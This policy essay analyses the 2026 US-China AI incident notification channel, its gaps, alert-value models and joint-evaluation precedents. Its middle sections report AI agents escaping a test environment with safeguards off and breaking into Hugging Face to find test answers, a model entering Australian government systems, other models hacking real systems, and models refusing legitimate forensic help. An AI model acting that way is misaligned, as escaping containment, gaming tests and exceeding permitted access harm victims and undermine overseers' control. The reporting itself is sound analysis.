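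Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) reported that at talks in Manhattan on 20 September, the US proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they began after about eighteen. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with the US Treasury in the lead. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) instead described the exchanges on AI as part of consultations on trade.

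By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September, China had accepted a channel. The two governments published separate texts, each with a single sentence on the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
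| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. American officials seem to use the term to mean AI in general, but an ordinary reader would take it to mean only the most powerful systems. If a modest image-recognition program in an air defence battery failed, one government could treat the failure as an AI incident and the other could say it had nothing to do with super intelligence.

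The Chinese text (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, which suggests that the governments see them as different projects. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders.

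In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the countries had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gave his account of the meeting but included no confirmation from China and no news of the channel.

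### What the governments have not announced

In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments do not appear to have publicly settled these questions by early December. They also have not said publicly whether the November exchange was a separate meeting or part of the Shenzhen summit.

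The American and Chinese governments may have settled some of this in private. The United States and the Soviet Union published their hotline agreement with an annex on teleprinters and spare parts, but Washington and Beijing don't have to do the same. Some arrangements would still work only if people outside government knew about them, because an engineer at an AI company can't report to an office whose existence is secret.

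According to EconoTimes, Bessent described an arrangement in which a government would give notice of serious incidents involving its own models. This leaves out some awkward cases. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack American banks, it is unclear whether China would owe a notice or know anything to put in one. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) describes another case, in which China learns that a model built in a third country is behaving strangely, buying up assets on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might want to warn Washington within minutes, although the model belongs to neither country.

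Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, a leaders' endorsement of the agreement "produces a channel rather than a process". This may be the best short description of the situation in early December.

### The IAPS design

The two IAPS papers are the fullest public proposals for filling the gaps. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which officials would agree on definitions and categories of AI risk, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and meet after an incident to review it. These functions depend on one another. For instance, a notice is hard to interpret without agreed terms, and a review after a false alarm could show which term caused the confusion. A coordinating group would oversee smaller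 groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists.

Karson and Koh focus on the notices themselves. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less accurate would not qualify. The definition is good at excluding trivial events, but it fits one of their own examples badly. They want the channel to cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has copied the weights but not used them has not yet endangered anyone, although this is when a warning would help most. Negotiators could add events that are likely to cause such harm, but this would lead to more argument about what is likely.

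The channel would have three tiers, with rules for when officials use each one and how it works. Karson and Koh base the tiers on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, draws between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The tiers therefore probably run from routine exchanges through warnings to emergency coordination, and a duty officer in Beijing would know from the tier alone whether a message was urgent enough to wake somebody up. For example, officials might send a monthly note about new ways of tricking models, or a same-day warning that a company had lost control of an agent. In the worst case, they might open a continuous link on which engineers from both countries compared what they saw.

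Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because reporting sounds like something a regulator can demand. Their proposed channel would be voluntary and carry no enforceable commitments. Both sides would use a standard form to save time in an emergency. They could base it on existing schemes such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

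#### Routine traffic

Both IAPS papers recommend that the two sides exchange ordinary messages between emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case. The Moscow hotline's operators tested their line every hour for much the same reason, since a test reveals a dead link or an untrained clerk before a crisis.

Sending routine messages on a hotline also has a political advantage, which China's record makes more important. If a line carries only emergency messages, every use is a political event, and reading or answering a message can look like a concession. If an office receives a message every week, nobody has to decide whether to open the next one. A government that wanted to show anger would have to stop the routine, and the other side would notice within days and could look for another channel. This advantage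 is plausible but untested between the two countries, because none of their crisis lines has carried routine messages.

It would be hard to find something to send every week, because American companies won't want their government to pass technical details to China, and Chinese companies will feel the same way about the United States. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested in the EconoTimes report that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. Public reports of flaws in models would be enough, even if the other side had already read them, because the point is to keep the office working.

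#### Leaving out blame

Karson and Koh would exclude attribution, intelligence exchanges and disputes over how to govern AI from the hotline. Officials would use other channels to deal with clearly hostile acts by a state. The American and Soviet navies had a comparable rule, which explicitly stated that reports of dangerous manoeuvres were not diplomatic protests.

The rule makes sense for accusations, because an office that has just been accused of sabotage might be less receptive to a later warning. But the rule can't apply as broadly as its wording suggests. When Washington tells Beijing that an American agent is out of control, it is also saying where the agent came from and that nobody ordered the attack. Without that information, the notice would do little to prevent a misunderstanding. A workable version would let each government describe its own systems but forbid it to accuse the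 other. Even this version would exclude the scenario of an unfamiliar model in a third country, since a warning about somebody else's model is close to an exchange of intelligence.

In the first hours of an incident, officials may not know whether they face a malfunction, a thief or a foreign intelligence service. If they have to rule out a hostile state before using the hotline, they will use it too late. They could instead send what they know at once and move the discussion to another channel if the incident proves hostile.

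#### Why China might agree to it

China has asked for concessions before joining earlier arrangements, and Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that it would do so again. They answer that neither side can demand concessions for something it also wants, and they see signs that both governments are now worried about AI. In the United States, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model appear to have moved the Trump administration towards closer oversight. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

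China's quick acceptance in September is consistent with this view. It is weak evidence, though, because China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a channel with no stated duties. The two sides have not announced any agreed red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander had thought were out of reach for now.

### Following one alert

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a winter day, an AI company in San Francisco discovers that an agent it was testing has got onto rented servers in Singapore and is using them to break into the computers of Chinese ports. It is 5 a.m. in Washington and 6 p.m. in Beijing.

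The company's engineers have to work out what they are seeing, because the same traffic could come from a faulty agent, a dishonest employee or a hacker who has stolen access. The engineers may want several hours to be sure, and the company's lawyers may want longer, since an early report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Much of the delay could come at this stage, before any government knows of the problem.

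In the IAPS design, the company would then have to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. CAISI has agreements with the main American developers, but these cover testing before release and don't by themselves ensure that anyone is on call overnight. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline was designed for alerting a foreign government. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start work on the channel anyway because waiting for reporting to mature could take too long.

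Washington must now decide whether to send a notice. Some officials will object that it would admit American responsibility, or show Chinese intelligence a weakness in an American model. Let *q* be the chance that China would otherwise trace the attack to the United States and take it as deliberate, *L* the harm from China's retaliation, *s* the share of that danger that a notice would remove, and *C* the cost of admitting the incident. Sending the notice makes sense if

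*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

With *L* at 100, *s* at one half and *C* at 10, Washington should send the notice if *q* is above 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the hotline's design could affect the decision. An agreed rule that a notice is not an admission of legal liability would lower *C*. If the rule halved *C* to 5, a notice would be worth sending whenever *q* was above 10 per cent. The formula also suggests that governments would have little reason to report an accident that stays inside one company's own computers, because its *q* is near zero, even if the other country's engineers could learn from it.

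A decision to send notice of an AI incident over the hotline could stall even if everyone favours it, because the State Department, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the White House might all expect to be consulted. A duty officer with written authority to send certain notices without consulting them would save hours. The presidents could grant that authority in advance, much as navies let a ship's captain signal a hazard without calling the capital.

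Beijing receives the message in the early evening. If the channel were a telephone, the call could fail at this point, as the calls of 1999 and 2001 did. If it is a written system, the remaining danger is closer to that of 1995, when a notice arrived but was not passed to the people who needed it. The foreign ministry's duty officer has to understand a technical message and pass it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which has to reach the ports. Someone also has to tell the military. A cyber unit that has not seen the notice but finds American software in Chinese ports may report an attack to the leadership, which would then have two conflicting accounts.

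China's leaders finally have to decide whether to believe the notice, which depends mostly on its details. If Washington lists the server addresses in Singapore and the ports' engineers find the same ones in their logs, the notice gains some credibility, though a deliberate attacker could also give up a list of servers it no longer needed. It would be better evidence if the company then shut the agent down and the intrusions stopped. China's leaders might still suspect a test of their defences, but they would at least have a reason to wait until morning before responding.

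The alert passes through six stages: detection, the company's report, Washington's decision, delivery, distribution inside China and the final judgment. If each stage works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the alert gets through all six only 53 per cent of the time. Raising each stage to 98 per cent brings the total to about 89 per cent, and drills and standard forms could produce much of that improvement. But the stages are not independent. A quarrel over Taiwan would make Washington slower to send the alert, Beijing slower to distribute it and China's leaders less willing to believe it, all at the same time. A channel that does well in drills could therefore do much worse in a crisis.

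### Soldiers or civilians

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel. They suggest that the State Department run the American side with support from CAISI, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese side, perhaps with the Cyberspace Administration in the lead. They argue that civilian agencies are closer to the companies and understand the technology, and that military channels are more likely to be disrupted by politics.

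The technical argument for civilian hosts is strong, because a defence ministry usually has no routine contact with the engineers who would first see a commercial model misbehave. The political argument is weaker, because although civilian hosts might give the channel some protection when relations worsen, there is no clear evidence that it would be much. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks, but it also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including talks on climate change and work against drug trafficking. The first AI dialogue was also civilian, and it lapsed after one meeting.

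The case for military hosts is that military officers are the people who need the information. In another scenario from christian.r's post, an American drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the drone does is unintended. The American navy would know first, and the Chinese officers who might shoot at the drone, or mistake it for the start of an attack, would need to know within minutes. Sending the message through two foreign ministries would repeat Norway's mistake. The Chinese military also answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so the foreign ministry cannot give it orders and may struggle to find the right officer. Military headquarters already have people on watch all night, which an AI testing office may not.

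Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels, including the maritime consultations and the Defense Telephone Link, for military AI that acts in the physical world. This seems better for drones and ships, provided that the militaries drop the 48-hour notice requirement. The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries have promised would be an obvious place to make that change. A civilian office could then handle runaway agents, stolen models and other incidents that begin in companies.

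Cyberattacks on ports or power grids may begin in a company, but the units that watch for them and might strike back are often military. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington is a partial model for handling such cases, since a State Department official runs it and the deputy director is traditionally a serving Air Force officer. Karson and Koh suggest a similar centre for AI, with a deputy from CAISI. For these attacks, it would be worth also having a military officer on duty, and asking China to do the same, so that one notice reached both the engineers and the people who might otherwise retaliate.

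The two countries' trade negotiators, rather than soldiers or diplomats, appear to be coordinating the AI talks for now. Fudan University noted their role after the May summit, citing Reuters, and saw a practical reason for it, since they met often and their channel was fairly stable. They are also senior enough to reach both presidents quickly. But they don't monitor computer networks, and they also have to handle a trade dispute that flares up every few months. Until the governments name an office, an urgent notice might have to go through Bessent's staff and He Lifeng's. Their next large task is to prepare for the leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December, where the two sides are due to return to tariffs.

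## What an alert would have changed in the incidents of 2026

An alert might have been useful in at least three AI incidents in 2026 before Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel in September, and in a fourth that December. Whether an alert could have helped depended largely on who found out about the incident first.

### A report about a Chinese ship

In the spring, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.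 The chatbot drew on public and classified material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer in the standard format, so it looked like any other intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

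An incident notice could not have helped here. American officials saw no accident of their own to announce while they believed the report, because they thought they had caught China smuggling. When they stopped believing it, they had nothing to explain, because the ship had continued its voyage without interference.

They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but it is hard to imagine a commander doing so. If the parts had been real, the question would have given the crew time to throw them overboard. China would also have denied the charge whether or not it was true.

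The United States did ask China such a question in 1993, when it accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but Washington did not accept the denial. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. A question backed by an inspection can therefore clear up a false report, but only if the side asking is willing to wait, which is unlikely during a war.

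If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to explain the boarding, and a written notice might have helped. But many in Beijing would have doubted that the cause was an analyst trusting a chatbot, just as many doubted the US explanation that a targeting error led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

An American military rule requiring analysts to mark any conclusion that came from a chatbot would probably have helped more than a hotline. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. A promise of human involvement would not have been enough, since people wrote, read and acted on the false report. People also caught the mistake, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

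### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the agent and that it had gone to law enforcement. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no culprit.

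The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. The agents had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's later technical report. Reuters heard a different account of when the company understood what had happened, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* summarises it. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

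| Date | Event | Who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI, according to two of Reuters' sources |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | Nobody yet, by OpenAI's account |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face | The two companies |
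| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Nobody would have alerted a foreign government over either event.

OpenAI says it worked out that it was responsible for the break-in a week after the break-in had ended. An alert then could have explained the damage, but it would have come too late to prevent any. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was more useful because he sent it while the American aircraft were on their way.

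The US government could hardly have sent an alert sooner, because Hugging Face had told the FBI about an attack from an unknown source, and the evidence identifying that source was in OpenAI's records. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, knew about the incident, but newspapers had already reported it by then.

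American law might not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the July break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it is doubtful that the break-in met every part of that test. Even a required report would need little more than a date and a short summary, and some state laws restrict what officials can pass on about models that companies use internally.

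Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found no process in the federal framework for companies to report publicly on harm done by unreleased models. The White House keeps the framework confidential, so it may contain a private procedure. If it doesn't, the US side of the alert channel depends on companies volunteering information that may embarrass them.

### If the victim had been Chinese

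Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, told the Washington Post that if the model had been Chinese, the break-in "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes her and describes how such an attack could lead to war. In its scenario, a criminal uses a capable agent to shut down part of the American power grid, hawks in Washington blame China, and the president retaliates. Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that officials were unlikely to blame China by mistake, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has generally been limited. NonZero answers that this assumes a president who employs careful advisers and listens to them.

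Joshi is probably right about an attack as mild as July's, in which nobody was hurt. An alert would also do little in NonZero's scenario, because neither government would know who the criminal was. The Hugging Face case is more awkward for the two governments. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have spent several days wondering whether the attack was American, while an American company had the explanation in its records.

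Beijing would then have had to decide whether to believe the explanation. After about a day of working with OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first public accounts described materially different routes into the system. Such a mismatch is normal between friendly companies during an unfinished investigation, but a Chinese security official could easily have taken it for a poor cover story.

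OpenAI's admission did not satisfy its own industry either. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. On 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Chinese investigators could not expect such access, and Beijing might not accept the findings of three researchers from American organisations.

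A Chinese victim would have had to rely mainly on its own logs, which it could have compared with whatever Washington sent. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. The American models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then finished the analysis in hours with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. So a Chinese company could probably have checked an American notice within a day, if the notice had contained enough detail.

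### The Australian health service

In June, one of OpenAI's models got into a foreign government's system. EconoTimes reported in November that, according to OpenAI, the model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. EconoTimes does not report when OpenAI noticed the intrusion or when the Australian government heard of it.

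An alert between governments would have added little here because Australia is a close American ally, the harm seems to have been slight, and OpenAI could have telephoned the agency directly. But if the same model had strayed into a Chinese ministry's systems, the ministry's security staff would have had good reason to call it spying.

Karson and Koh's definition of an AI incident would probably miss such a case. A threshold based only on harm leaves out harmless accidents that look hostile, which are among those a rival is most likely to misread. The two governments could also require a notice whenever a company's agent enters the other government's non-public systems, however small the damage.

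American intelligence agencies would probably dislike that rule. They break into Chinese systems on purpose, and a notice about an accidental intrusion might prompt a search that turned up a deliberate one. China's agencies would have the same objection. However, governments expect to be spied on and seldom respond with force, so leaving a small intrusion unexplained may do little harm.

### The weaknesses in encryption

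On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. The United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed to The Record that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. There is no public sign that anyone told Beijing before the announcement.

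An alert would have warned China about a weakness that its banks and ministries probably share. Nothing had malfunctioned, and there was no attack for China to misread. But a weak code that a rival still trusts is valuable to an intelligence agency, so Washington had a reason to stay silent that it lacked in the other cases. Beijing may suspect that American agencies could read some of its messages, and an alert would not remove that suspicion if it were correct.

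The public statement gave China much of what a private notice could safely have contained. It revealed that a weakness existed, that the newer American standards were unaffected, and that the two companies were speeding up their own switch to them. If the United States had told China when it told Britain, China would have gained a little time, and the gesture might have been useful. But the notice would also have given Chinese codebreakers an early hint about where to look, and Chinese officials might well have distrusted American advice on which codes to adopt.

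### What an alert is worth

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much an alert is worth when some alerts are false. Suppose a government finds that an AI agent from a rival country has broken into one of its networks, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival did it deliberately. Suppose also that the rival sends an alert after 80 per cent of accidents, and sends a false alert to cover 20 per cent of its attacks.

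Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 700 would be accidents, and 560 of those would bring an alert. The other 300 would be attacks, and 60 of those would bring a false alert. So 60 of the 620 alerts would be false, and an alert would lower the chance of an attack from 30 to about 10 per cent. Of the 380 intrusions with no alert, 240 would be attacks, so the lack of an alert would raise the chance to about 63 per cent.

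In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before any message, *h* the share of accidents that bring an alert and *f* the share of attacks that bring a false one, the chance of an attack is

after an alert: *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

after silence: *p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*))

| Accidents that bring an alert | Attacks that bring a false alert | Chance of attack after an alert | Chance of attack after silence |
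|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 60% | 24% | 46% |
| 30% | 20% | 22% | 33% |

If attackers send false alerts 60 per cent of the time, an alert lowers the chance only to about 24 per cent. The alert still helps, but a nervous government might not find it very reassuring.

The last column shows a less obvious result, which is that silence becomes incriminating once a working channel exists. Without a channel, the victim would learn nothing from silence and its estimate would stay at 30 per cent. With one, the more reliably a rival reports its accidents, the worse it looks when it fails to report one. The channel lowers the victim's suspicion in most of the 1,000 intrusions and raises it in the rest, but the average is still 30 per cent.

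Whether the channel makes the world safer depends on how sure a government must be that an intrusion was deliberate before it retaliates. Without the channel, a government that retaliates when it puts the chance above 20 per cent would respond to all 1,000 intrusions, 700 of them accidents. With the channel, it would retaliate only after silence, and 140 of those cases would be accidents. A government that requires more than 60 per cent would never retaliate without the channel, but with it would retaliate after all 380 silences. Many of those would be real attacks, but 140 would be accidents, so if the aim is to avoid fighting over an accident, the channel makes things worse. If Joshi is right that governments are patient about cyberattacks, misreading silence may therefore be a bigger danger than disbelieving an alert.

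The events of 2026 suggest that 80 per cent is too hopeful a figure for accidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in August. If such accidents often go unreported until another company's makes the news, the 30 per cent row may be closer to the truth, and silence is then very weak evidence. The disclosures also suggest that accidents are fairly common, which should lower the starting estimate. If it were 10 per cent instead of 30, silence would raise it only to about 31 per cent, even under the more hopeful assumptions.

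The absence of an alert is also weak evidence of an attack in the first few days. OpenAI says it took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect its agents with Hugging Face. If only 10 per cent of accidents brought an alert within three days, and 5 per cent of attacks brought a false one, silence on the third day would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 30 to just 31 per cent. A Chinese official who took three days without an alert in July as proof of an attack would have been badly wrong. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on how long an investigation may take, and by sending a holding message when one side has found something odd but can't yet explain it.

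Washington and Beijing could also let the victim's government ask about an incident. The channel Bessent described relies on the government whose model is involved to raise the alert, but in July the victim was the first to notice. Delangue wrote afterwards that Hugging Face had suspected one of the leading AI companies because the agent was so sophisticated. If his company had been Chinese, Beijing could have asked Washington whether any American developer had been testing such an agent that weekend, and CAISI could have called the few companies capable of building one. If Reuters' sources are right, something similar happened by accident, since OpenAI recognised its own agent only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. But asking also reveals to a real attacker how much the victim has discovered, and a government that is sure it has caught its rival, as the Americans were with the Chinese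 ship, may not think to ask.

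## Whether rival states can test AI systems together

A government is more likely to believe a rival's alert about a faulty AI agent if both measure faults and dangers in the same way. If they test differently, they can disagree in good faith about the same model, and each may suspect the other of lying. Joint evaluation, in which two or more governments design, run or interpret a test together, could prevent some of these disputes. The closest precedent for joint evaluation between enemies involved nuclear bombs.

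### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They couldn't agree on how to measure the explosions, so the treaty remained unratified. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to try to resolve the dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided that each country would set off one explosion at its own test site and both teams would be there to measure it.

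The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each team brought its own instruments, so the scientists could compare methods on the same blast. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and record how quickly the shock wave crushes it. Soviet officials preferred to estimate the size of the explosion from distant seismometers. The cable measures the explosion's size but reveals little about how the bomb works, and a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) praised the method's "nonintrusiveness". The two governments then agreed on a protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

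Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The weapons laboratories had never worked together, and both sides say their later cooperation began with the experiment.

AI lacks several of the conditions that helped in 1988. The two governments had already agreed that what mattered was the size of the blast, measured in kilotons, and they had signed a treaty to which the result would apply. An AI test produces a score on a set of tasks, and people then have to argue about how much danger that score indicates. The 1988 test also destroyed the bomb, whereas a rival that received a model for testing could keep a copy. The scientists who understood the bombs worked for their governments, while most of the people who understand the best AI models work for companies. The James Martin Center also calls the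 experiment a product of the thaw under Gorbachev, which supports the sceptics who think better relations have to come first.

### What a rival would learn

Governments can share their test methods, the danger thresholds at which they would act, or their results without giving each other access to the model itself. Granting that access is the most extensive option.

Sharing test methods reveals the least, partly because many are already public. Anyone can download Inspect and Moonshot, the programs that the British and Singaporean institutes use to run tests. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. A Chinese engineer can therefore learn a good deal without any dialogue. Elicitation methods, which get a model to do its best in a test, are more sensitive. Better instructions can raise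 a score by several points, and a rival that learns these methods can also use them to get more out of a model outside tests.

A threshold is the level of ability at which a government would review a model, delay its release or warn another country. A government that discloses its thresholds shows rivals what it fears and what it is prepared to let through. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the government should review. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that published thresholds could reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. China's nearest equivalent, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, is public and grades risks that include weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

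The two governments could describe thresholds in ordinary words and keep the tests secret. For example, they might agree that any model that can break into a defended company network without human help is a concern. Each would then know that the other shared this concern, but they might still disagree about whether a particular model could do this.

A rival that sees test results learns what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. If the US government reported that an American model could be tricked into writing malicious software, attackers could use that information until the company fixed the fault. A government can also mislead its rival by choosing which results to share.

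Access to a model reveals the most about it, but the United States and China don't have equal access to each other's models. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so American testers can examine them without permission. The leading American models are closed. To test one, a Chinese institute would need either a connection for sending it questions or a copy of its weights, which would effectively give the institute the model.

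Even a connection would produce answers that a Chinese company could use for distillation. How much it could gain depends on the test. If testers sent 6,000 questions and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, they would collect six million tokens, far fewer than the billions that American agencies accused Chinese companies of taking. Long hacking tests could produce far more. In July 2026, American and British testers gave a Chinese model ten attempts at one simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. That could come to a billion tokens for a single exercise, though many of them would be text that the model reads rather than writes.

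Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Even American companies find it hard to arrange such access to each other's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to a further round of stress tests in 2026.

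### Joint tests among friendly governments

Most practical experience with joint testing comes from a group of government institutes that began meeting in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three joint exercises, though the United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

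| | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Several, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |

The first exercise was deliberately easy, but the teams still got different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent on a set of primary school sums and the United States scored it at 96.4 per cent, although both had shown it the same worked examples. When the teams shared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used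 different software to pick out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

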